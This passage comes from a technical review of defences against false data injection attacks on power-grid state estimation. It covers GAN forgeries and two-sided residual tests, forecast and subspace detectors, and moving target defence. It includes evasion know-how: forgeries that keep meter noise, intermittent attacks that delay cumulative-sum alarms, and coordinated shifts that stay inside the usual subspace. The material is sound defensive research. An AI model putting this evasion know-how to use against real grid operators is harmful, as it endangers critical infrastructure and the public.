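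The residual test results are less trustworthy. For a 30-bus system with 71 readings and 29 unknowns, a chi-square test with a 5% false-alarm rate should have a threshold of about 58. Razzaque and Hira set their threshold from the data, at 330,000. The gap suggests that the noise levels used in the test did not match the readings. Such a loose test could miss errors that an operator's estimator would flag.

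Islam, Kurban and colleagues ran a harder trial in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, trains two neural networks against each other, one to produce forgeries and the other to tell them from genuine data. The trial used the AC model of a 300-bus system with sensors at 87 buses and a year of hourly demand from PJM, a US grid operator. The attacker had past readings from the compromised sensors and could alter only their data.

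The table gives detection rates for this attack. The last column is the sum of the absolute errors in estimated demand at every bus, divided by the total demand.

| Sensors compromised | Ten learned detectors, average | Chi-square test | Error in estimated demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 18% | 16% |
| 30% | 12% | 13% | 20% |
| 60% | 11% | 12% | 23% |
| 100% | 22% | 23% | 31% |

At a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the best learned detector, a graph network that also used AC consistency checks, caught only 26% of attacks on average, even though the detectors' training data included labelled examples of the attack. Errors at individual buses totalled 4.1 GW on average but mostly cancelled out, so the estimate of total demand was off by only about 30 MW, which an operator who checked only the total would probably not notice.

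Islam and colleagues also tested a generator that replaces the genuine readings from compromised sensors with invented ones. When the attacker controlled every sensor, the chi-square test detected only 4% of these forgeries, while the learned detectors detected 88%. When the attacker controlled fewer sensors, the chi-square test detected all the forgeries because the invented readings conflicted with the genuine ones. Liu, Wu and Liu study full-replacement attacks.

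### Why forged readings lack meter noise

Many generators learn by reconstructing readings from partial or compressed information, with a penalty for squared error. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) notes that the guess with the lowest average squared error is the conditional mean, the average of all the values consistent with the available information. For the throw of a fair die, this guess is 3.5. A forger who wrote down 3.5 for every throw would minimise the average squared error, but the record would be obviously fake.

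If a line carries 100 megawatts and its meter has random errors of about 1 megawatt, genuine readings scatter around 100. A model that can predict the power flow but not the meter's errors outputs 100 every time.

Missing noise is hard to detect in the raw readings because load changes move them far more than noise does. If ordinary load variation has 100 times the variance of the noise, removing all the noise reduces a reading's total variance by only about 1%. State estimation makes the loss easy to measure because it subtracts everything that a change in the grid's state could explain.

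Liu, Wu and Liu show this by treating the AC model as linear around one operating point. The residual is then approximately

r = S(z − h(x₀))

where x₀ is the operating point and S is a matrix that removes the effect of any small change in the grid's state (SH = 0). When the readings are genuine, only the noise e remains, so the residual is Se. Its covariance, which describes how much the residual varies in each direction, is SΣSᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the meter noise.

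Let c be the information from which the generator constructs its forgery. An ideal generator trained on squared error produces the average state-dependent reading given c, plus E[e | c], the part of the noise that c reveals. S removes the first part, leaving only S·E[e | c]. The law of total covariance divides the meter noise into a predictable part and an unpredictable part:

Σ = Cov(E[e | c]) + E[Cov(e | c)]

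The forged residual contains only the predictable part, so its covariance is

SΣSᵀ − S·E[Cov(e | c)]·Sᵀ

Because the subtracted term is never negative in any direction, the forged residual varies no more than a genuine one, and it varies less wherever c does not fully determine the noise. If a forgery kept half the standard deviation of the noise in every direction, the noise-weighted sum of squared residuals, J, would average a quarter of its normal value, or about 10 instead of 41 on a 14-bus system with 41 degrees of freedom.

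In practice, a generative model also makes reconstruction errors, which increase the residual. The argument therefore holds only as a tendency, and experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

The trace is also easier to detect when a grid has many redundant readings. In the three-bus triangle, which has only one consistency check, genuine noise often produces a small J by chance. Even if a forgery kept only a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch it only about a quarter of the time. With 41 checks, the same test would catch practically all such forgeries. The test would therefore be much less useful in distribution grids with few meters.

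### The two-sided test

Liu, Wu and Liu tested the idea on AC versions of the 14-bus and 118-bus systems, with 68 and 591 readings respectively. They took 15-minute load data from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, and simulated 8,000 sets of readings for each system. The meter noise was Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1% of each reading's nominal value.

The attacker had past readings and could replace all the readings sent to the control centre, but had no model of the grid. The three forgery models were a neural network that generates the full set of readings from a small subset, an autoencoder, and a GAN combined with an autoencoder.

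The standard test was compared with a two-sided test, which also raises an alarm when J is too low. The two-sided test's limits were set from 1,200 normal sets of readings so that about 2.5% fall below the range and 2.5% above it. On the 14-bus system, the normal range was 25.0 to 59.7. The rates for normal readings in the table are false-alarm rates.

| System | Readings | Median J | Standard test | Two-sided test |
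|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | Normal | 40.2 | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| | Filled in from a part | 7.7 | 3% | 93% |
| | Autoencoder | 10.0 | 1% | 89% |
| | GAN with autoencoder | 1.9 | 5% | 92% |
| 118-bus | Normal | 354.7 | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| | Filled in from a part | 16.0 | 4% | 99% |
| | Autoencoder | 12.4 | 5% | 99% |
| | GAN with autoencoder | 8.0 | 2% | 99% |

The median J of the forgeries was between 4 and 44 times lower than normal. Almost all the detections came from the lower limit on J. The extra check took less than a microsecond on the 118-bus system, compared with 45.5 milliseconds for the state estimation that operators already run.

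A false-alarm rate of 4% would be too high in a control room, but the forged residuals are so small that a stricter lower limit could work. With Gaussian noise, J on the 14-bus system should fall below 15 only about once in 15,000 normal sets of readings. The medians in the table are all below 15, so that limit would still catch more than half of each kind of forgery.

Classifiers trained on older attacks detected generated forgeries poorly. Liu, Wu and Liu trained three classifiers on raw readings that included conventional consistent injections, and each had an F1 of at least 0.96 on such injections. Against the generated forgeries, a neural network had an F1 of zero in all six cases, and XGBoost, the best of the three, scored between 0.52 and 0.69. With equal numbers of normal and forged samples, a detector that always raises an alarm has an F1 of 0.67, so even XGBoost's scores are no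 evidence of useful detection.

An attacker might hope to stop training while the reconstruction errors still make up for the missing noise. Liu, Wu and Liu tested this by tracking two of the 14-bus generators through training. The autoencoder's median J fell from 256 early in training to 2.6 at the end, passing through the normal range. But J varied so much between individual forgeries that many lay outside the range even when the median was normal. The two-sided test's detection rate never fell below 61%, and it was at least 73% at every stage where the standard test caught 6% or less.

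The experiment provides less evidence about how much harm the forgeries could do. On the 14-bus system, the autoencoder's forgeries always changed the estimated readings by a larger percentage than they changed the raw readings, typically 1.38 times as large. This ratio doesn't give the size of either change. An autoencoder learns to reproduce the readings it receives, so a very accurate one would leave the operators with nearly correct data.

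The simulated loads may also have made forging measurements easier. Liu, Wu and Liu distributed demand among the buses in proportion, whereas real demand varies more independently from place to place. A generative model might reconstruct data with that variation less accurately, and the larger errors would raise J again. The standard test might then catch more forgeries, while the lower limit might catch fewer.

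### Why ordinary outlier detectors miss it

Liu, Wu and Liu also gave the full list of residuals, one per meter, to three standard outlier detectors. An isolation forest, which flags samples that random splits of the data quickly separate from the rest, caught at most 0.5% of the forgeries. A one-class support vector machine and an autoencoder caught at most 6%. All three flagged about 5% of normal samples, so the isolation forest flagged forgeries less often than normal samples.

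These detectors raise an alarm when a sample lies far from the bulk of the normal data, but forged residuals lie too close to the centre. With 41 independent sources of noise, many small errors add up, and a genuine residual typically lies about 6.4 standard deviations from zero (the square root of 41). A forgery with a J of 8 lies only 2.8 away. The normal model assigns this forgery a high probability density, even though genuine residuals rarely fall so close to zero.

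Supervised classifiers did much better with the same residuals. With only 100 labelled examples each of normal and forged readings, a support vector machine had an average F1 of 0.99, compared with 0.67 on the raw readings. XGBoost improved only from 0.93 to 0.96, so some classifiers could also detect the forgery from the raw readings. But Liu, Wu and Liu trained a separate classifier for each kind of forgery, and operators rarely have labelled examples of an attack they have not yet experienced.

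### Other kinds of noise

Real meter errors may not be Gaussian or independent. Liu, Wu and Liu tested how different kinds of noise affect detection, using the autoencoder attack on the 14-bus system and retraining it for each kind. The two-sided test detected 98–100% of forgeries when the noise was Gaussian, whether its standard deviation was 0.5% or 3% of the nominal reading. Other noise distributions reduced the detection rate.

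| Noise at a nominal 1% | Two-sided test | Supervised classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Uniform | 88% | 99% |
| Laplace, with more large errors | 85% | 99% |
| Student's t, with many more large errors | 76% | 99% |
| Correlated between meters | 70% | 99% |

Correlated meter errors probably help the forger in two ways. A generator can predict part of one meter's error from another's and so keep more of the noise. Correlated errors also make J vary more in normal operation, so the lower limit must be reduced to avoid false alarms. Frequent large errors have a similar effect on the limit because they raise the average J but leave it low for many normal sets of readings.

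Neither explanation fits uniform noise, which has no extreme errors. Some of that drop may come from differences between training runs and data sets. With 1% Gaussian noise, the detection rate for the same kind of attack on the same test system was 89% in the main experiment and 99.8% here.

The false-alarm rate of the two-sided test stayed between 4% and 6% because Liu, Wu and Liu reset its limits for each kind of noise. The standard test, which took its threshold from the chi-square distribution, flagged 22% of normal readings when the noise was correlated. An operator would therefore have to set the limits from genuine data and update them when meters change. The supervised classifiers kept a high detection rate throughout but had false-alarm rates of 6–10%.

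### Forgeries that keep the noise

All these results are for generators that were not designed to evade the two-sided test. Liu, Wu and Liu exclude attackers who adapt to a test of the residuals and leave them to future work. This exclusion matters more than any of the detection rates, because the trace comes from how these generators learn.

*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) shows that when damaged data such as images are restored, the estimate with the smallest average squared error, the conditional mean, generally doesn't have the same distribution as the original data. A random draw from the distribution of possible originals, given the damaged data, does. Its average squared error is twice as large, because it varies as much around the conditional mean as the true value does. An attacker has no reason to minimise squared error if a larger error makes the forgery more convincing.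 Generative models can therefore, in principle, produce readings with realistic noise.

An attacker can also avoid the problem by adding changes to genuine readings instead of replacing them, which preserves their noise. The two-sided test therefore flags a consistent injection no more often than normal readings. The physics-constrained attack that Islam and colleagues tested works this way. Its residuals may be somewhat too large where the learned physics is wrong, but there is no particular reason to expect them to be too small.

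Liu, Wu and Liu also found that their forgeries had the wrong pattern of residuals. They measured this with the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the residuals vary. On the 118-bus system, it was 69.1 in normal operation and between 1.2 and 2.8 in the forgeries. A forger who only made the residuals larger could match the usual J, and so defeat the two-sided test, while still leaving this pattern. Liu, Wu and Liu have not yet developed a detector that finds such patterns without labelled attacks.

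Individual meters may have distinctive noise as well. *NoiSense* (2017) identified 44 sensors in water treatment and distribution systems from their noise, with up to 97% accuracy. It treats noise as a fingerprint that a replacement sensor or forged signal may fail to match. If power meters differ in the same way, a forger would have to imitate each meter's noise. Long records of past readings would also help the forger do this, since they contain the noise as well as the signal.

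The detection rate minus the false-alarm rate is a lower bound on the total variation distance between forged and normal data, which ranges from 0 to 1. For each of the three generators in the experiment, that distance was at least about 0.85 on the 14-bus system and about 0.95 on the 118-bus system. These forgeries passed the standard test even though they were statistically very far from normal. The experiment gives no such bound for an attacker who reproduces the noise, and the distance could then be much smaller.

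## Checking behaviour over time and against usual operating patterns

A consistent injection passes the residual test because the false state is physically possible. An attacker who searches among such states can often find one that a trained classifier also accepts. But the state may still be unusual for the grid, or differ too much from the state a few seconds earlier. A detector that keeps past state estimates can check for both.

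### Three uses of physics

Researchers call a detector physics-based if it uses physical equations as a test, as a penalty when training a neural network, or as separate relations between components.

Bad-data detection tests readings against the power-flow equations. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) similarly tests them against relations around the loops of a grid. In the DC model, the angle differences around any loop add up to zero, which is why the third reading in the three-bus triangle equals the first minus the second. In simulations on systems of 14 to 118 buses, these relations helped separate normal readings from injections that an attacker had learned to construct from data. An exactly consistent injection satisfies every loop relation, so in that case checking them adds nothing to the residual test.

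A penalty raises the network's training error whenever its outputs violate the equations, so the network learns to produce states that nearly obey them. But all possible states obey the equations, so the penalty can't help the network tell a true state from a false one. If the network detects consistent injections better than the residual test does, the improvement must come from its training data, which show what states are usual.

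Relations between components, such as the rule that no current flows through an open breaker, are more specific. Checking them can provide information beyond the residual if they involve something the state estimator doesn't use, such as a control setting or an earlier reading.

### Forecasting the next state

Load usually changes gradually, so recent state estimates are a good guide to the next one. Hoque and colleagues forecast a phase angle with Holt's method, which tracks the current level of a series, ℓ, and its slope, b:

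ℓₜ = αx̂ₜ + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)

bₜ = β(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)bₜ₋₁

Here x̂ₜ is the latest estimate of the angle, and the weights α and β, between 0 and 1, set how quickly the level and slope adapt. The forecast for the next step is ℓₜ + bₜ. The detector divides each forecast error by its usual standard deviation to get a normalized error, u.

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up these errors so that small but persistent ones count. In the form that *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives, the running total is

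Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + |uₜ| − δ)

The test raises an alarm when the running total S passes a threshold, then resets S to zero. The allowance δ is slightly larger than the average error in normal operation, so S keeps falling back toward zero. For example, normalized Gaussian errors have an average size of 0.8. With δ at 1 and a threshold of 5, an attack that raised the average to 1.2 would typically set off the alarm within about 25 steps, even if no single error stood out.

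*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* calculates how far an attacker can push a process without triggering the cumulative test, and does the same for a chi-square test that judges each measurement separately. It uses the difference to measure the value of keeping a history. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) applies both tests to phasor measurements and describes the cumulative one as more sensitive to subtle, persistent errors. The benefit depends on which quantity the test accumulates. An injection consistent with the grid model leaves the state-estimation residual unchanged at every step, so accumulating that residual does not reveal the attack. The injection does change the forecast error, because it shifts the estimated state.

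According to *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018), an attacker who knows how a cumulative test works can delay the alarm by attacking intermittently. The attacker still risks detection, because the readings are partly random and the attacker can control the running total only on average.

A slow, steady drift also evades the forecast test because Holt's method follows trends. When a false angle starts to rise by 0.02 degrees per step, the forecasts lag at first. The slope b then adapts and the errors return to normal, however far the angle drifts.

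### Distance from the usual states

A false angle that drifts too slowly for the forecast test to detect may still become inconsistent with the other angles. Loads across a region tend to rise and fall together, so ordinary states lie close to an operating subspace with far fewer dimensions than the full state space.

Principal component analysis finds this subspace from past data. Hoque and colleagues subtract the normal average from each state variable and divide by its normal standard deviation, which gives a standardized state, q. The analysis then finds the K directions in which q varied most. The distance of a new state from the subspace is

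ρ = ‖(I − P)q‖

where the matrix P projects q onto the K directions and I is the identity matrix. A cumulative-sum test on ρ raises the alarm.

Suppose demand in the triangle always moves both angles in proportion, so x2 is 0.6 times x1. The operating subspace is then a line. An injection that raises x1 from 1.0 to 1.1 leaves no residual, but it moves the state 0.051 off the line (without standardizing, for simplicity). The distance is the same whether the attacker makes the change at once or over an hour. But if the attacker also raises x2 from 0.60 to 0.66, the state is back on the line and looks exactly like a 10% rise in demand.

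The choice of K affects what the test can detect. If K equalled the number of unknowns, no state could lie outside the subspace and the test would detect nothing. Hoque and colleagues tested each candidate K on held-out normal data and chose 6 dimensions for the 14-bus system, which has 27 unknowns, and 8 for the 118-bus system, which has 235. A common alternative, keeping enough directions to explain 99.9% of the variance, gave 20 and 165 because the noise in estimated states spreads in all directions. On the 14-bus system, any K from 4 to 20 detected slow drifts about equally well.

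A detector can also learn a subspace from the readings themselves. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* uses this approach to detect injections that barely change the readings but shift the estimated state a lot. According to the paper, standardizing each meter separately breaks the match between the subspace in the data and the one defined by the grid's equations. The detector instead divides each complete set of readings by its overall size. On systems of 14 to 118 buses, it had higher F1 scores than an isolation forest and several neural networks.

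### Slow drifts on two test systems

Hoque and colleagues compared the forecast and subspace tests using an AC estimator and a consistent injection that grew steadily. They ran 50 attacks at each growth rate and aimed for alarms in 5% of normal runs. The combined test uses the larger of the two scores. The table gives the detection rate for each drift per step.

| System and test | 0.50° | 0.25° | 0.10° | 0.05° | 0.02° | False-alarm rate |
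|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus, forecast | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 4.5% |
| 14-bus, subspace | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.3% |
| 14-bus, combined | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| 118-bus, forecast | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 6.7% |
| 118-bus, subspace | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.1% |
| 118-bus, combined | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 5.6% |

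At the slowest drift, the forecast test detected attacks on either system little more often than it raised false alarms. The subspace test detected every attack on the 14-bus system but only about half on the 118-bus system. On the larger system, it raised an alarm in just one of 90 normal runs, fewer than intended, so a looser threshold might have detected more attacks.

The forecast test also often missed small sudden changes. On the 14-bus system, it detected 50% of 0.25-degree steps and 8% of 0.10-degree steps, while the subspace test detected 100% and 50%.

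In these experiments, faster attacks are also larger. Over runs of equal length, a drift of 0.50 degrees per step ends with a false angle 25 times as large as a drift of 0.02 degrees per step. The state's distance from the subspace becomes clearly abnormal, at three standard deviations, once the false angle reaches about 0.36 degrees. The slowest attack on the 14-bus system reached about 0.46 degrees by the end of the run, which was large enough for the test to detect.

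Hoque and colleagues suggest that on the 118-bus system the error may still have been too small for the subspace test to detect when the run ended, but they haven't measured the corresponding limit. If they are right, longer runs would raise the subspace test's detection rate. Longer runs would do little for the forecast test, because its errors return to normal once it has adapted to the drift. A simplified calculation wrongly predicted that the subspace test would catch nearly all these attacks, so it left out something that matters on the larger system.

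The subspace test therefore limits how large an error an attacker can introduce into a single angle more than how quickly the attacker can introduce it. On a line whose end angles differ by 10 degrees, an error of 0.36 degrees changes the estimated power flow by about 4%.

### How much of a false shift falls outside the subspace

Hoque and colleagues argue that an attacker can't hide a bias in one state variable, because on average 88% of the bias's "energy" falls outside the 14-bus subspace. The share is at least 63% for every state variable and is 89% for the angle they attacked.

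The 88% average is less informative about the grid than it seems, because almost any six-dimensional subspace that treated the state variables fairly evenly would give a similar result. Energy normally means squared length, but the squared shares outside any six-dimensional subspace of a 27-dimensional space average exactly 21/27, or 78%. The 88% figure therefore makes sense only as a share of length, for which the highest possible average is the square root of 21/27, or 88.2%. The minimum of 63% is more informative, because it shows that no single variable can move freely within this particular subspace.

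Neither figure limits an attacker who changes many state variables together. If 89% of the length of a shift in the target angle lies outside the subspace, about 46% lies inside it, so a coordinated change that stays entirely inside the subspace could move the target by one standard deviation. Its total length over all 27 variables would be only about 2.2 standard deviations. The attacker's main difficulty would be access, because changing angles across the grid means altering readings from many substations.

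Hoque and colleagues acknowledge this gap and cite earlier research in which such attacks got past a similar test, but they did not test a coordinated attacker themselves. A detector could also measure how far a state lies along the subspace, which would catch extreme values, but it would still accept a false state that resembled the same grid on a slightly busier day.

### Following the dynamics of the grid

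A model of how the grid physically responds is harder for attackers to skew than a forecast based on recent trends. *Detecting Cyber Attacks in Power System AGC Using a Drifted Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process* (Du, Wang and Guo, 2026) uses such a model to protect automatic generation control, which relies on readings of frequency and power flows between areas.

In the model, the power flow between two areas changes at a rate proportional to the difference between the areas' frequency deviations. If an attacker adds a small constant error to one area's reported frequency, the flow should keep changing for as long as the error lasts. Genuine flow readings will not show this change, so comparing them with the reported frequency reveals the error. An attacker could avoid this mismatch by altering both readings to fit the model.

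The detector treats the readings, x, as fluctuating at random around an equilibrium, μ:

dx = A(x − μ)dt + S dW

The matrix A describes how each quantity responds to the others, dW is random noise, and S sets its size. The detector repeatedly estimates A from recent readings and raises an alarm when selected entries leave their usual range. It needs no load measurements or detailed model of the power stations. Du and colleagues report that it caught coordinated attacks that evaded an earlier model-based detector and was faster than an autoencoder trained on sequences of readings.

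### When normal operation changes

Legitimate changes in operation can also trigger these tests. In the model Du and colleagues use, a new load level moves the equilibrium, μ, but leaves A unchanged, so it need not cause an alarm. Starting or shutting down a power station changes A, because A depends on the inertia of the rotating machines. The detector calculates its alarm limits from recent estimates to keep false alarms low as load fluctuates. These limits could also follow a slow enough attack, for the same reason that Holt's method does.

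A subspace test is more prone to false alarms from genuine changes, because it treats movement in any new direction as suspicious. If the line between the two non-reference buses in the triangle goes out of service while the power entering each bus stays the same, the angle x1 rises from 1.0 to 1.4 and x2 falls from 0.6 to 0.2. This genuine state is 0.55 away from the usual line of states, more than ten times as far as the attack that raised x1 by 0.1.

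Operators normally know which lines are out of service, so they could prepare a separate subspace for each likely grid layout, using simulated power flows where they have no records. Unplanned outages would be harder to prepare for and would cause false alarms when operators were busiest. Adding more conditions to the training data would reduce these alarms, but it would also enlarge the subspace and give an attacker more directions in which to move the state unnoticed.

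The false-alarm rates that Hoque and colleagues report come from fresh runs of the same simulated load model, so they don't measure how the test would respond to new conditions. Varied loads may not enlarge the subspace much, however. When each load followed its own independent cycle, the number of directions needed to explain 99.9% of the variance rose only from 5 to 6, presumably in states without estimation noise. Real daily and seasonal demand might enlarge the subspace somewhat more, and Hoque and colleagues leave a test on measured loads to future work.

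### Overlapping relations in a water network

Water networks provide evidence on whether many separate physical relations make forgery harder. Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, had a large language model write such relations for a benchmark network with 43 signals, including tank levels, pump flows and pressures. The model received a description of the plant and tools for testing its proposals on a year of normal hourly data. It then submitted between 4 and 24 relations, each of the form

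r = g − θ·h

where g is a quantity such as the flow through a pump, h lists the quantities that should determine it, and least squares fits the coefficients θ to normal data. The detector scales each residual so that 1 marks the edge of normal behaviour, and it raises an alarm when the largest one passes a threshold. Once fitted, it runs without the language model.

The final test covered three months and included seven attacks, most of which hid their effects by replaying old readings or shifting current ones. The best version, written by Claude Opus 5.5, flagged 87% of the total attack time on average over five design sessions, and 89% of its alarms were correct. The strongest of six comparison detectors used principal component analysis and measured distance both from the usual subspace and along it. It flagged 35% of the attack time, and 90% of its alarms were correct.

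The difference was greatest when the attacker concealed the effects. In four such attacks, checking the physical relations kept the alarm on for 82–99% of each attack, while no comparison detector kept it on for more than 36%. But when an attacker altered a tank-level reading on its way to a controller and the level reported to operators stayed in its normal range, checking the relations kept the alarm on for only 19% of the attack.

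Ruzbahani and colleagues attribute the improvement to how little each relation varies in normal operation. Suppose a pressure reading has a standard deviation of 10, but its difference from the value implied by a neighbouring pressure has a standard deviation of only 0.5. A false change of 3 is well within the reading's normal variation, but it is six standard deviations for the relation. Principal component analysis can easily miss such a change because it concentrates on the largest variations, which in a water network come from daily demand and pump switching.

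Ruzbahani and colleagues also argue that overlapping relations force an attacker who forges one reading to forge others. A false tank level has to agree with the flows into the tank and the pressures at nearby pumps, and forging those readings breaks further relations unless the attacker forges more. One attack supports this argument, because replayed readings from one pumping station disagreed with genuine readings from the station next to it. But all the attacks came from a fixed benchmark, so no attacker adapted to satisfy the relations, and Ruzbahani and colleagues did not measure how many sensors such an attacker would need. On power grids, the power-flow equations already force an attacker to forge additional readings, though Liu, Ning and Reiter found that these often involve only a small share of the meters.

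The language model's relations depended heavily on testing against data. Removing the testing tools lowered the best version's F1 score by 0.28, while hiding the plant description and signal names lowered it by only about 0.02.

### Learned rules on a grid testbed

Hudani, Haseeb and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Generate Invariants for a Smart Grid*, searched automatically for relations in data from EPIC, a small working power grid built for research. They used association rule mining, which finds rules of the form "if X, then Y". They kept a rule only if Y was true whenever X was and both were true in at least 60% of the samples. Four recordings of normal operation, each 20 to 32 minutes long, produced more than 100,000 rules.

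Some of these invariants follow from physics. For example, if apparent power (the combination of real and reactive power) is zero at a meter, real power there is also zero. Others may only reflect how the testbed was running that day, such as the rule that if a certain generator's current is zero, the real power at a meter in another part of the grid is also zero.

A rule with no exceptions in a short recording can still cause many false alarms. The largest recording has 863 samples. Even if those samples were independent, a rule that held in all of them could still fail up to about 0.35% of the time (at 95% confidence). With one reading a second, a single rule could then cause up to about a dozen false alarms an hour.

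The rules are also coarse, because the method needs yes-or-no values. For example, any phase voltage within 5% of 240 volts counts as normal, so changing a reading from 235 to 245 volts breaks no rule. Hudani and colleagues manually checked the rules they list, but they did not test them against any attacks or measure false alarms.

### Estimating the true state from false readings

Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Without Adversarial Training*, train a physics-informed neural network with a penalty based on the power-flow equations. The network estimates voltages and phase angles from the real and reactive power at every bus of the 118-bus system. It is designed to keep its estimates close to the true state even when an attacker has altered the inputs, but it doesn't raise alarms.

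Training reduces errors in voltage magnitudes and angles, along with violations of the real-power and reactive-power equations. The network learns how much weight to give each of these four errors, L₁ to L₄, by minimising the sum of

½e^(−2s)L + s

over the four, with a separate adjustable value s for each. Raising s gives an error less weight but adds to the total, so training can't simply ignore the errors that are hard to reduce. A further penalty applies if the equations receive too little weight compared with the data.

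Falas and colleagues trained the network on 14,822 normal sets of readings and tested it on false but physically plausible ones. Its average error relative to the true state was about 0.0054, in mixed voltage and angle units. Learning the weights during training reduced the error by 55%, from about 0.0120 for a network with fixed weights.

It is unclear how much protection this provides. The neural network estimates 235 unknowns from 236 inputs, so it has almost no redundancy for identifying a false reading. If the altered inputs fit a false state, an estimator that follows them accurately will return that state. To stay near the true state, the network must rely more on patterns in its training data than on its inputs, and it could then also misjudge a genuine but unusual state. The average error also covers all 118 buses, but each attack targeted a zone of only 10 to 16, so small errors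 elsewhere can hide large ones inside the zone. Falas and colleagues don't report how an ordinary least-squares estimator performs on the same attacks.

The simulated attacker knew the grid model and the residual limits, and looked for the largest false shift that stayed within those limits. The attack was not adapted to the neural network. An adaptive attacker could look for false inputs that produce the largest errors in the network's estimates.

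## Changing the grid and securing its meters

When forged data follow the same distribution as normal data, a detector that uses only those data can't do better than chance. To catch the attack, the defender needs information or control that the attacker lacks. The operator can secure some meters, change the grid so the attacker's model of it becomes outdated, or hide a random signal in the commands and look for its effect in the readings.

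### Meters the attacker can't alter

In the three-bus triangle, the meters read x1, x2 and x1 − x2. If the first meter is secure, the attacker can't shift x1 without leaving a residual, but can still shift x2 by altering the other two readings. If the first two meters are secure, any injection leaves a residual, because those two readings determine the whole state.

The same reasoning works for any grid in the DC model. A consistent injection adds Hc to the readings and must leave every secure reading unchanged. Let Hₛ contain the rows of H that belong to secure meters. The attacker then needs a non-zero c for which

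Hₛc = 0

No such c exists if Hₛ has rank n, the number of unknown angles. The operator therefore has to secure at least n meters (13 on the 14-bus system and 117 on the 118-bus system), chosen so that their readings alone determine the state. Securing fewer meters still helps, because each independent secure reading removes one dimension from the space of possible injections.

As in the earlier example with the first meter, an attacker who controls only the third meter can still hide a change of 0.034 in the noise about half the time. But this change moves each estimated angle by only 0.011.

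Cost is the main obstacle to securing meters. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, list secure meters and independent checks by phasor measurement units among the early defences, and note that both need expensive new equipment. Phasor units can reduce the number of devices needed, because each one can be used to determine the phase angles at neighbouring buses as well as its own. It can measure the currents on the lines that meet at its bus, and the operator can calculate the voltage at the far end of a line from the voltage and current at the near end.

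An authenticated unit attaches a cryptographic code to each message, which lets the control centre check who sent it and whether anyone altered it on the way. The code can't show whether the measurement was right. Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues warn in *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (2024) that attackers may be able to forge the satellite time signal that phasor units rely on. On a 60 Hz grid, a clock error of 46 microseconds shifts the measured angle by one degree, and the message still passes the cryptographic check.

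If the operator has secured only the minimum number of meters, losing one of them makes consistent injections possible again. In the triangle, an attacker who takes over the secure first meter and also controls the third can shift x1 unnoticed. To withstand the loss of any one secure meter, the operator must secure at least n + 1 meters, chosen so that the remaining ones still determine the state. Securing all three meters in the triangle achieves this, so an attacker who takes over one of them leaves a residual.

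### Making the attacker's model wrong

In a moving target defence, the operator changes the grid or the detector so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Lakshminarayana and colleagues cite the 2015 attack in Ukraine, in which the intruders first spent months gathering information.

The most studied version changes the reactance of transmission lines, which determines how much power flows for a given difference in phase angle. D-FACTS devices attach to individual lines and adjust their reactance on command. Utilities use them mainly to steer power flows and reduce losses. Changing the reactance changes the matrix H to H′, so an injection built for H generally does not fit H′.

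Suppose the operator raises the reactance of the first line in the triangle by 20%. Its meter now reads x1/1.2, so the third reading should equal 1.2 times the first, minus the second. An attacker who relies on the old model and raises the first and third readings by 0.1 leaves a residual of 0.011. With the same meter noise as before, the chi-square test catches this injection 19% of the time, up from 5% before the change. If the attacker raises both readings by 0.3, the test catches the injection 90% of the time.

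Some injections remain hidden. An attacker who shifts only x2 alters the second and third readings, and the operator has not touched those lines. According to *Multi-stage Moving Target Defense* (2022), an outdated injection stays hidden only if some other false state produces the same changes under the new matrix, so that Hc = H′c′. No non-zero injection meets this condition if the combined matrix [H H′] has rank 2n. *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) relates the number of hidden injections to the same rank. They form a space of dimension

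2n − rank [H H′]

In the triangle this is 4 − 3 = 1.

Adding meters at the buses does not help, because the power entering a bus is the sum of the flows on its branches both before and after the change. The rank therefore can't exceed the number of branches, and a defence that exposes every outdated injection needs at least twice as many branches as unknown angles. The 14-bus system has 20 branches and 13 unknown angles, so at least 6 of the 13 dimensions stay hidden however the operator changes the reactances. A bus with a single line is never protected, because any flow on that line fits some angle. In the DC model, changing reactances therefore exposes no outdated injections on a tree-shaped street network.

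### What it costs and how much it catches

Published limits on the change in reactance range from 20% to 50% of the normal value, according to *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids* (2021). Larger changes generally expose more attacks, but they also raise the cost of running the grid, which *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids* (2018) measures as the increase over the cheapest possible dispatch of power stations. The paper compares the defence to insurance because the operator pays whether or not an attack occurs.

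*Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) tested several ways of choosing the changes, with devices on 20% of the branches and a limit of 50%. The attacker used the old grid model, and the residual test had a 5% false-alarm rate.

| How the operator chooses the changes | 118-bus, detection rate | 118-bus, extra cost per hour | 300-bus, detection rate | 300-bus, extra cost per hour |
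|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing detection against cost | 95.7% | $5,300 | 94.1% | $18,600 |
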